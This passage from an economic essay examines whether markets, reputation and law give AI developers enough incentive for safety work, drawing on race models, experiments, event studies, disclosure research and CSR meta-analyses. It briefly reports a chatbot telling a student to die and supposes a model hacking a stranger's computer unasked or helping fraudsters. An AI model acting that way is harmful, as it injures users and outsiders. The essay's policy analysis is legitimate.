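Choi and colleagues model a more ordinary decision, whether to release a product now or test it first, and theirs is the model that comes closest to including reputation. Two developers each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first period or test it and decide in the second. A safe product earns 1 per period if its developer has the market to itself, and half that if two developers share the market. An unsafe product costs its developer L and then leaves the market. A developer that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other arrives.

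Suppose, with invented numbers, that each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe and that L = 10. Testing finds every fault, and both periods count equally. The products rest on similar technology, so the chance that both are safe is 85.5%, higher than the 81% it would be if their faults were unrelated. Releasing an untested product loses money in the first period, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If the first developer to release keeps 70% of the market, a developer's expected profits over both periods are:

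| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tests first | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Developer releases now | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Releasing now is better whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and earn 0.42 each, when they could have earned 0.47 if both had tested first. If the first to release keeps only 60%, a developer gains by rushing only when its rival rushes, so they may both rush or both test first. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both rush a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first to release keeps 55%, both developers test first.

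Developers also stop rushing if the penalty for an accident is large enough. With k at 70%, both developers test first once L exceeds about 12.4 times a period's profit. In the paper L is legal liability, but lost customers would have the same effect. Whether the race overrides reputation therefore depends on the size of the penalty that developers themselves face.

A penalty that is right for a single developer may not stop competing developers from rushing. A monopolist's interests match society's when the penalty L equals D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society (not the delay cost) and C is consumers' gain per unit of profit. With D = 40 and C = 3, the right L is 10. In the example, two competing developers facing that same L still rush.

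Competition can also make developers too slow. If tests are poor and the two products are likely to share the same faults, each developer would like the other to release first and reveal the faults. Both may then hold back a product they would have released if they had decided together. Both this result and the race depend on the assumption that developers can withdraw an unsafe product after one period without further harm.

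### When two developers would stop

Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace g, slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

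If the danger is a constant hazard λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- When λ < (1 − g)(α − β), both race. Slowing to the safe pace would cost them more in lost growth than the disaster risk does, even if they did it together.
- When λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and both keeping to the safe pace are stable.
- When λ > (1 − g)α, racing by both is no longer stable, because a firm does better to slow down even if its rival never does.

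The second threshold is higher because a firm that slows alone loses the benefit of its own progress, while its rival's progress still hurts it.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, two evenly matched firms are worth 0.40 each per unit of current profit if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to slow down together. But in one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead races because it would get only 0.340 by slowing down against a rival that never does. In this middle range, the firms are stuck racing only if each expects the other to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes the common comparison with that game, in which racing is always the better choice, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

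Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms see only the models their rivals have released, and not those still in development, a firm can build up a lead before anyone notices. In the middle range, firms keep to the safe pace only if the gap between development and release is short enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop development but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though competition can take them further than a monopolist would go. With one set of parameters, the monopolist stops after 1.9 units of development, while the leader can reach 3.5 under competition, where the hazard is almost twice as high. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a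 fanatic who would never stop.

Openness helps in these two models and hurts in Armstrong's. The difference comes from how developers can respond to what they learn about a rival. Armstrong's teams can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to match a rival's restraint, and in the later model they can speed up again if the rival races ahead.

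Both papers assume that a disaster ends the profits of everyone in the industry, which gives selfish firms their reason to stop. An accident that mainly hurt outsiders would add little to λ as the firms count it, so both would race, as in the first case.

### People playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in the final analysis. Pairs of participants played the heads of rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

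| Choices in a round | Payment to each player |
| --- | --- |
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

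The prize makes a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum risk, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins and expects about 99 units, with a 10% risk of a setback. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects about 7 units.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions: that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

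The findings about rivalry come from analyses not planned in advance. The clearest finding concerns imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048), but this estimate is not significant without an adjustment for what players did in the first round (p = 0.11). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between rivals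 than that laggards cause it. Its players also had no customers to lose, could not harm anyone else, and were not managers with years of profits at stake.

### What happens when safety sells

Most of these models leave out the first view's main mechanism, customers who pay for safety. In Armstrong's model, the teams have no customers. In Gan's model, developers give customers a large share of their computing power but earn nothing from it during the race, which Gan lists as a limitation. Tsoy's model includes customers who pay for safety but has no release dates.

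A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, raised a related point: a team may need some safety for its product to work in the real world at all. It is easy to add this to the model. Let a fraction m of each unit of safety come back as a better product, so that a team's score becomes c − (1 − m)s. Cutting safety now buys less speed, and the teams settle at

s = μ / ((1 − m) × e × n)

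With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when safety's benefit to the product recovers none of the handicap it imposes (m = 0). If the benefit recovers half the handicap (m = 0.5), both teams choose complete safety. Five teams would need m = 0.8. When m is above 1, safety gives a team an advantage in the race. A moderate benefit to the product can therefore stop two developers from cutting safety to win, but a crowded industry needs a much larger one.

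The other doubtful assumption is that a disaster ruins everybody. If a failure instead hurts only the winner and gives the runner-up a chance, safety with the same two teams settles at 0.78 rather than 0.5, because a careless winner can lose the prize to its rival. This is closer to the truth for most accidents so far, such as a car recall.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the race between the United States and China. In the model, a catastrophe that would harm both countries equally, whichever caused it, does not affect either country's decision about when to move. The race ends only if a catastrophe would harm the country that causes it more than it would harm the other.

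Still, penalising the winner may not be enough to deter unsafe choices. In the experiment, only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, and participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90%.

### Evidence that would decide between the assumptions

The race models and their rivals differ in their assumptions about facts that outsiders can partly observe, starting with how long a lead lasts. If a rival matches a developer's better AI model a few weeks after its release, the developer may keep most of the customers it gained or lose them again. In the release example, both developers test before releasing if the leader keeps less than about 56% of the market, and both rush if it keeps more than about 62%. If business customers switch AI models freely, D is small and the race models give little reason to expect developers to rush.

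Share prices can help show who bears the losses from an accident. If an incident at one developer lowers its rivals' shares, investors see a shared danger, as in Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. If the rivals' shares rise, investors expect customers to switch to them, so carelessness hurts the developer responsible. The two effects can cancel out, so if rivals' shares barely move, the question stays largely open.

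A third test is how developers react to each other. Gan predicts that rivals slow down only a little when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a stronger response if the promise is credible, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the others. If a developer announced a delay for safety reasons and its rivals could verify it, their response would help test these predictions, particularly if they were about to release their own models.

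The hardest fact to establish is whether safety work slows a developer down. An outsider would need to know how much time passed between the end of each model's training and its release, how much of that time went to safety testing, and whether the tests also improved the product. Developers have these records, which would show whether safety is a handicap, as in c − s, or partly a way of building something customers will pay for.

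## The case that markets punish harm to customers but not to outsiders

In the first view, customers punish a careless company because they could be its next victims. The third view concerns victims who never did business with the company. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream, like those on the Gulf coast after BP's spill, can't punish the company by buying less because they don't buy from it. Its customers could, but the plating is as good as before, so they have no direct reason to pay less.

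On this view, a company that harms third parties loses little more than the fines and damages it pays. It loses more when it harms the people it trades with, such as customers and investors, because they also change the terms on which they deal with it. Economists can test this with share prices. If the view is right, a company's market value should fall by much more than its fines and damages after it harms customers or investors, and by about the amount of those fines and damages after it harms anyone else.

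### What is left after fines and damages

Researchers estimate the reputational penalty by adding up the abnormal returns on the days when news of the misconduct came out, converting the total to money, and subtracting everything the company had to pay.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, did this for accounting fraud, where the victims are investors. US authorities pursued 585 companies for misreporting their accounts between 1978 and 2002, and 384 of them had the data that the calculation needs. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value on the days when news about their cases broke. Their combined loss was $152.5 billion:

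| Part of the loss | $ billion | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements of investors' lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated share price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Remainder (reputational penalty) | 101.5 | 66.6% |

The third row is necessary because fraud inflates the share price. Suppose a company has assets of $100 on its books and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150. If its managers overstate the assets by $10, investors value it at $165. When the truth comes out, the value falls back to $150, and that $15 drop is a correction, not a penalty. To estimate the correction, the researchers multiplied each company's largest write-off during its case by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

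For every dollar of false value, a company lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputation figure is generous because it is the remainder, and so includes managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls. But 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and the calculation misses whatever they lost after that. As the theory of reputation predicts, the reputation loss was larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises that customers and suppliers have to take on trust.

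Environmental violations mostly hurt people who live nearby. The 1999 working paper by Karpoff and colleagues covers 283 cases that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1980 and 1991. They compared the fall in the share price at the first news of an allegation or charge with the legal bill, including clean-up costs, and then repeated the comparison without the doubtful figures:

| Cases included | Average fall in share price | Average legal bill, as a share of market value |
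| --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 with an actual or threatened penalty | 2.11% | 36.68% |
| The same, without five in which the penalty far exceeded the company's value | 2.05% | 2.85% |
| Only cases in which the actual penalty is known | 1.55% | 1.70% |

In every row, the legal bill is at least as large as the fall in market value, which leaves no loss to attribute to reputational damage. This comparison assumes that investors guess the eventual bill correctly on average.

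*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) extended the study to 478 violations up to 2000 and reached the same conclusion. According to Mirova's summary of the same title, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value in the 148 cases with a documented penalty, while the average share-price loss was 0.62%. Part of the gap arose because the newspaper first reported some cases only when the company settled, by which time investors probably knew. Without those cases, about a fifth of the loss is left over as a reputational penalty, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines lost more market value when the news first broke, but the type of harm made no difference.

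Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the original result. In more recent data, they again found an insignificant reputational penalty, and the fall in share prices was smaller. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent.

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who gets hurt, so a better comparison would keep the kind of company and the regulator the same and vary only the victim. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes close by studying fines that British financial authorities imposed between 2001 and 2011. British rules also made it easier to separate reputational losses from the penalty itself. The authorities normally announced the misconduct and the payment together, and only once a case was over. Investors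 almost never sued, so shareholders didn't have to estimate the cost of later lawsuits.

From 341 announcements, Armour and colleagues kept the 83 about listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped cases in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, the company had changed owners or other news came out around the same day. That left 40. They sorted these by victim and measured the cumulative abnormal return over three days:

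| Victims | Cases | Typical misconduct | Average abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers or investors | 26 | Mis-selling products, announcing news late | −2.62% |
| Third parties | 14 | Weak checks on money laundering, failing to report trades | +0.24% |

The companies paid on average 0.26% of their market value in fines and compensation, which explains only a small part of the 2.62% loss. Armour and colleagues put reputational losses at nearly nine times the fines. They also ruled out lost profits from the business the regulator had stopped as the explanation.

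The third-party result is less secure than the table suggests. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out an average loss of about 2%. Seven of them were failures to report transactions, which may not have hurt anyone very much, so investors may have reacted little because the offences were minor. The environmental studies partly answer this objection, because their cases include poisoned land and a burst tank of radioactive gas. Together, the studies support the third view fairly well for older industries.

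### Which AI harms fall on outsiders

When an AI model gives wrong answers or leaks a customer's files, the harm falls on paying customers, who can leave. Mistakes that hurt a customer's own clients can also lower the developer's fees, as in Tsoy's model.

Developers don't lose business in the same way when a customer uses a model to harm someone else. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing scam messages has reason to keep paying for it. His victims may never learn which model he used, and a developer that blocks him loses a sale. The same goes for someone who uses a model to break into another company's systems. A catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer.

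Company filings give some evidence of which of these harms developers expect to pay for. US law requires listed companies to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures to test whether harms caused by AI become financial risks for the companies behind it. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

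Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human on a sample. The researchers then checked whether the company had ever warned of the type of harm that occurred. Half the time it had not, and the share depended heavily on the kind of harm:

- Companies disclosed the risk in 67% of system failures, in which a system broke down, gave false information or had a security hole.
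- They disclosed it in 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media.
- They missed 41% of the incidents that hurt individuals or organisations, and 78% of those that hurt society as a whole.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings disclosed the risk of the first type of harm but not the second. This gap in disclosure also appears within individual companies, so differences between careful and careless companies don't explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its social harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and none.

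Fraud is the most relevant category for AI developers. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these incidents someone misused the AI system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. When companies had not warned of fraud beforehand, they added a warning afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for incidents in general. Allmendinger and colleagues take this as a sign that companies disclose harm to outsiders in their filings only after someone pressures them.

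Their categories only roughly match the third view, though. A system failure can hurt outsiders, as when a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian, and the researchers did not sort incidents by whether the victim was a customer. They also observed warnings, not costs. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even the risks behind incidents that hurt them directly, perhaps because one incident hardly matters to companies of that size. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were unlisted during the period, although OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

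Economists call a gap between private and social costs, like the one between P and H, a market failure. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI has one, and that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe because they keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the most serious risks. The ratio alone doesn't prove that safety spending is too low, since safety research might cost less. But little outside the companies forces them to spend more on safety. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

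### Why the largest harms escape even a perfect market

Suppose the market worked perfectly, and customers, investors and courts together made a developer pay for every dollar of harm it caused. The developer would still do too little about the worst risks, because P can't exceed the company's value. Take an invented developer worth $200 billion that can cut the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.5%:

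| Harm from the incident | What the developer pays | Value of the safety work to shareholders | Value to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |

Shareholders and society have the same interest in preventing harm up to $200 billion. Beyond that, shareholders' interest in prevention stops growing even as the harm increases. If the safety work costs $3 billion in testing and delay, shareholders will reject it even when it is worth $100 billion to society.

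The limit can also make a dangerous plan attractive to shareholders. Suppose the same developer can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to add $20 billion to its value and a fast plan that has a 99% chance of adding $30 billion and a 1% chance of bankrupting the company and causing $20 trillion of harm. Shareholders would prefer the fast plan, which is worth 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 200 = $27.7 billion to them, although its expected harm is $200 billion. Well-informed investors would bid up the shares when the company announced the fast plan, and an event study would show a positive abnormal return.

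Smaller companies reach the limit sooner. One of the five environmental cases that Karpoff, Lott and Rankine set aside was a $1.8 billion lawsuit against Charter Co. over dioxin poisoning, for far more than the company's market value. They presumed that the newspapers had overstated such claims. But if a claim like that were accurate, the victims could not collect all of it.

Some of a developer's shareholders, such as pension funds, also own shares in the companies a catastrophe would ruin, which gives them a reason to vote for caution. But the developer's share price reflects only the developer's own profits, so it doesn't give managers who follow it the same reason to be cautious.

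Insurance could cover the part of the loss that exceeds the company's value, if insurers had enough money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could be too big for any one insurer, and potentially for all of them together. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. But Anthropic has little to gain by exaggerating the limits of what insurers can cover.

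### Putting outside harm on the company's books

The economist Gary Becker's work on crime implies that a company's legal and reputational penalties together should on average equal the harm it does. If harming outsiders brings no reputational penalty, the legal penalty therefore needs to be higher. Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should fine companies much more for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers. Legal penalties also have to allow for incidents that nobody traces. If courts can link only one in four AI-assisted frauds to the model used, the developer pays the full expected cost only if damages are four times the harm.

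Current fines in Europe are large by ordinary standards but fall well short of this. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the British regulator Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and that the European Union can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for AI practices that its AI Act prohibits. A developer with $60 billion of revenue would pay at most $4.2 billion under the AI Act rule, even if it had done $20 billion of harm. Private lawsuits can exceed these ceilings, but they can't recover more than the company is worth.

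Compulsory insurance could make a developer bear the cost of harm larger than its own assets, because it collects the money before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could cause a $2 trillion incident, and the law required it to insure the whole harm. Safety work that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would lower a fair premium from $20 billion to $10 billion, and that saving would equal the work's value to society. If insurers would cover only $50 billion, the same work would lower the premium by $0.25 billion. The developer would still have its own $200 billion to lose, so the work would be worth $1.25 billion to it, compared with $1 billion without insurance. Insurance on that scale would add little to a large developer's incentive. It could matter much more for a small developer, whose own assets would not cover even a modest accident. However, insurers would be guessing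 at the risk of a kind of incident that has never happened.

Requiring disclosure costs a government much less. One such rule, known as double materiality, would have companies report harm to the public as well as risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms only as they might become costs to Anthropic, and proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement". He has a stake in the proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that would feed into such a statement.

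There is some evidence that disclosure can improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after mining companies had to report their safety records in financial filings. But disclosure only helps if readers of the filings can act on them, and the AI record is not encouraging so far. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents and rewrote their warnings in response to only 1%. The changes in behaviour that the researchers found followed pressure from courts, regulators or the press. For example, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

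Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer to use the tax system. They argue that American politicians resist rules that would slow US developers but not Chinese ones, and that a tax break for safety would avoid this problem. Their plan includes a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

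In the condition R + (q × P) > C + D, the credit lowers C, the consumer incentives raise R, and recapture could raise P. In the earlier example, three extra months of testing left the developer $110 million worse off. A credit that refunded the full $50 million cost of the testing would still leave it $60 million short, because the credit would not cover the cost of the delay. Closing the remaining gap through recapture would require the government to take back $3 billion after an incident, because the testing lowers the chance of one by only two percentage points.

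Unlike liability, a credit pays the developer for safety work whether or not an incident happens. The company's value therefore doesn't limit the credit, which could support research on catastrophes whose damages no court could make a company pay. But the public bears the cost, and officials would have to decide which research counts as safety, which is hard because the same work often makes a model more capable.

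### How harm to outsiders can still reach the company

Defenders of the first view reply that the people and firms a company deals with care about more than how it treats them. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine collected versions of this argument about pollution: customers may boycott a polluter, suppliers and employees may ask for more money to work with it, and a waste company with a bad record may struggle to get permission for its next incinerator. These costs would all show up in the loss that remains after fines and damages, which on average was too small to detect. Mirova points out that the 2005 study ends before social media and mandatory sustainability reporting, which may have made outsiders' complaints more expensive for companies. The replication by Brady and colleagues on newer data counts against this, though an average can hide large losses at a few companies.

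Regulation is a stronger form of the reply, because governments can act for people who have no other way to put pressure on a company. Before 2024, companies' filings missed 85% of the incidents in which AI systems discriminated against groups of people or produced toxic content about them. Since then, they have missed 3%. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European rules for online platforms and AI, and Allmendinger and colleagues could not separate the causes. It still shows that companies can start treating harm to outsiders as a financial risk within a few years. For disinformation and damage to the news media, which rarely give any one person a claim, the share missed fell only from 99% to 96%.

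AI may also differ from electroplating in a way that helps the first view. A customer can't judge the quality of plating from the chemicals in a sewer, but an AI developer sells the same model to everyone. If a model breaks into a stranger's computer without being asked to, a bank that uses it will wonder whether its own systems are safe, so the developer should lose business even though the victim was an outsider. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model that helps a fraudster may still serve the bank well, and some customers will prefer a developer whose models refuse less.

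Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows how far a customer's wishes can diverge from outsiders' interests. As Nolan recounts, the company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. The government was a customer, but most of the people Anthropic's restrictions would protect are not. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that other customers may delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

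## Does responsible conduct raise financial performance?

Anthropic's stand against the military may win it some customers and lose it others, and nobody can yet work out the net effect. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied a similar question for ordinary companies by comparing their profits or share returns with their record of corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means voluntary spending or conduct meant to benefit people other than shareholders. Many measure that record with ESG ratings, which agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance conduct. If reputation sustains safety work, companies with better records should tend to do better financially.

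These studies measure roughly R + (q × P) − C rather than R alone, the extra revenue or cheaper finance that good conduct brings in, because profit also reflects the cost of that conduct and any accidents it prevented. If a company spends $60 million a year on good conduct and earns an extra $60 million from customers who like it, its profit doesn't change, even though the customers did reward it. So if good conduct roughly paid for itself, we would see a weak link between conduct and profit.

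### How strong the link is

The best-known attempt to combine the evidence is *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), a meta-analysis that merged the results of 52 studies, with 33,878 observations, into one estimate. It found that companies with better social records tended to do better financially. The average correlation was 0.18 before any adjustment, according to *ESG and financial performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015), which lists it beside the results of 24 other meta-analyses.

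A correlation of 0 means two things have no tendency to rise and fall together, and a correlation of 1 means they move in perfect step. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in companies' financial results that goes along with differences in their conduct. The last column below expresses the same relationship as a chance, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Share of variance | Chance that a company in the better-behaved half is also in the more profitable half |
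| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.18 | 3% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.36 | 13% | 62% |

A correlation of 0.18 leaves about 97% of the variation in financial results unexplained, but it could still be worth a good deal of money. Suppose that return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns) has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across companies. A correlation of 0.1 then means that a company whose conduct is one standard deviation better than average earns one point more. If the conduct causes the difference, a company that would otherwise earn 5% makes a fifth more profit.

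People often quote a larger figure from the 2003 paper. TIAS's *Corporate social and financial performance* (2008), a business school's summary, gives it as 0.36. The difference is a correction for noise. If researchers measure conduct or profit badly, the errors hide part of any true link, so Orlitzky and colleagues scaled the raw correlation up to make good the loss. The usual formula is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

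where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real. Doubling the figure, as they did, amounts to assuming that about half the variation in each measure is noise. The technique is standard, but it also doubles any bias in the original studies.

Later estimates are lower. *Does it Pay to Be Good...And Does it Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) reports an average correlation of 0.13 between responsible conduct and financial performance across 214 studies. Of the circumstances it examined, only the exposure of misdeeds changed the link markedly. Investors and customers seem to react more to news that a company has behaved badly than to evidence that it behaves well. For an AI developer, avoiding the penalty for an incident therefore looks like a better reason for safety work than earning a reward for it.

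Friede and colleagues combined 25 meta-analyses covering 1,902 studies, with some overlap. The average raw correlation between ESG and financial performance was between 0.11 and 0.12, or 0.15 after correcting for noise. Their definition of ESG was broad enough to include research on employees' skills and on how boards run companies, and a link between skilled staff and profit is weak evidence on whether markets reward safety.

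### Why counting positive studies misleads

Friede and colleagues are best known for reporting that roughly 90% of studies find a "nonnegative" link between ESG and financial performance. That figure comes from sorting studies by whether they found a statistically significant positive result, a significant negative one, or neither, and comparing the totals. In the main count, 47.9% of the studies were positive, 6.9% negative and the rest neutral or mixed.

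A 90% share of nonnegative results is not evidence that good conduct raises profit, because the nonnegative group includes studies that found no effect. If conduct had no effect on profit and every researcher tested honestly at the usual 5% level, about 2.5% of studies would find a significant negative result by chance and the other 97.5% would be nonnegative. The 47.9% share of significant positive results is better evidence, because chance alone would produce only about 2.5%, and something else must explain the excess.

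The share of studies that find a significant positive link depends heavily on how large the studies are. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of 100 companies would find a significant positive result about 17% of the time, and a study of 800 companies about 81% of the time. Counting positive results could therefore make the same link look doubtful in small studies and well established in large ones. Counting also gives a correlation of 0.02 in a huge sample the same weight as one of 0.3. Estimating an average effect across studies avoids both problems.

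The counts are more useful for comparing types of study. Of the studies of individual companies, 56.7% found a positive link, compared with 15.5% of the studies of investors' returns from portfolios or funds chosen for good conduct. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?*, a review of newer research from New York University's Stern business school, finds a similar split. It reports robust evidence that sustainability pays for companies, while ESG investing has on average returned about the same as ordinary investing.

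Responsible conduct can improve a company's financial performance without raising its shareholders' returns. If everyone knows that a company is well run, its share price already reflects this, and someone who buys the shares today gets an ordinary return. Some investors may even accept a lower return to own companies they approve of, which gives those companies cheaper finance, a part of R. Poor returns for ESG investors are therefore weak evidence against the view that responsible conduct raises financial performance.

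### The studies nobody published

So many published studies may be positive because researchers whose results disappoint them don't write them up. Rost and Ehrmann (2014), in *Reporting Biases in Empirical Management Research*, checked for this in 162 studies containing 2,263 separate estimates. Small studies are imprecise, so if researchers published everything, the small ones would scatter evenly on both sides of the true value. If most of them land on the high side, the low ones are probably missing. Rost and Ehrmann measured the lopsidedness by fitting a line through all the results:

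effect / SE = b₀ + b₁ × (1 / SE)

SE is a study's standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its estimate. The slope, b₁, estimates the real correlation. The intercept, b₀, should be zero, because a study too imprecise to detect a correlation should on average report no detectable one. A positive b₀ means that imprecise studies report strong results too often.

They found a positive b₀ in their own sample and in the studies behind the two older meta-analyses. Correcting for it shrank the link everywhere:

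| Set of studies | Average correlation | After the correction | Share of variance after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rost and Ehrmann | 0.075–0.090 | 0.033–0.037 | 0.1% |
| Margolis and colleagues | 0.133 | 0.037–0.051 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Orlitzky and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.124 | 1.5% |

The last average is higher than the 0.18 above because Rost and Ehrmann used 51 of the studies and took one average figure from each. They fitted the line to their sample in six ways, and the corrected correlation was distinguishable from zero in only two.

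In high-impact journals, 72% of studies reported a significant positive result, compared with 30% in low-impact journals. Studies that ignored industry, lasting differences between companies and time lags reported a significant positive result about twice as often as studies that allowed for them. Rost and Ehrmann suspect that studies with weak methods get published only when they find the expected result.

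Friede and colleagues calculated that it would take at least 717 further studies with null results to make their average effect statistically insignificant, and took this to rule out selective publication. Rost and Ehrmann had already objected to this kind of calculation in earlier reviews. The objection is sound, because the calculation tests whether unpublished studies could eliminate the effect, not whether omitting them has doubled the estimate.

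Rost and Ehrmann's correction can be too large, though. Suppose the true correlation is 0.03, half the studies cover 100 companies and half cover 10,000, and only significant positive results are published. The slope of the line would then be about 0.01, a third of the true value. Rost and Ehrmann also acknowledge that small studies may differ from large ones for reasons other than selective publication. The true average correlation probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures, at roughly 0.04 to 0.1.

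### Whether the conduct causes the profit

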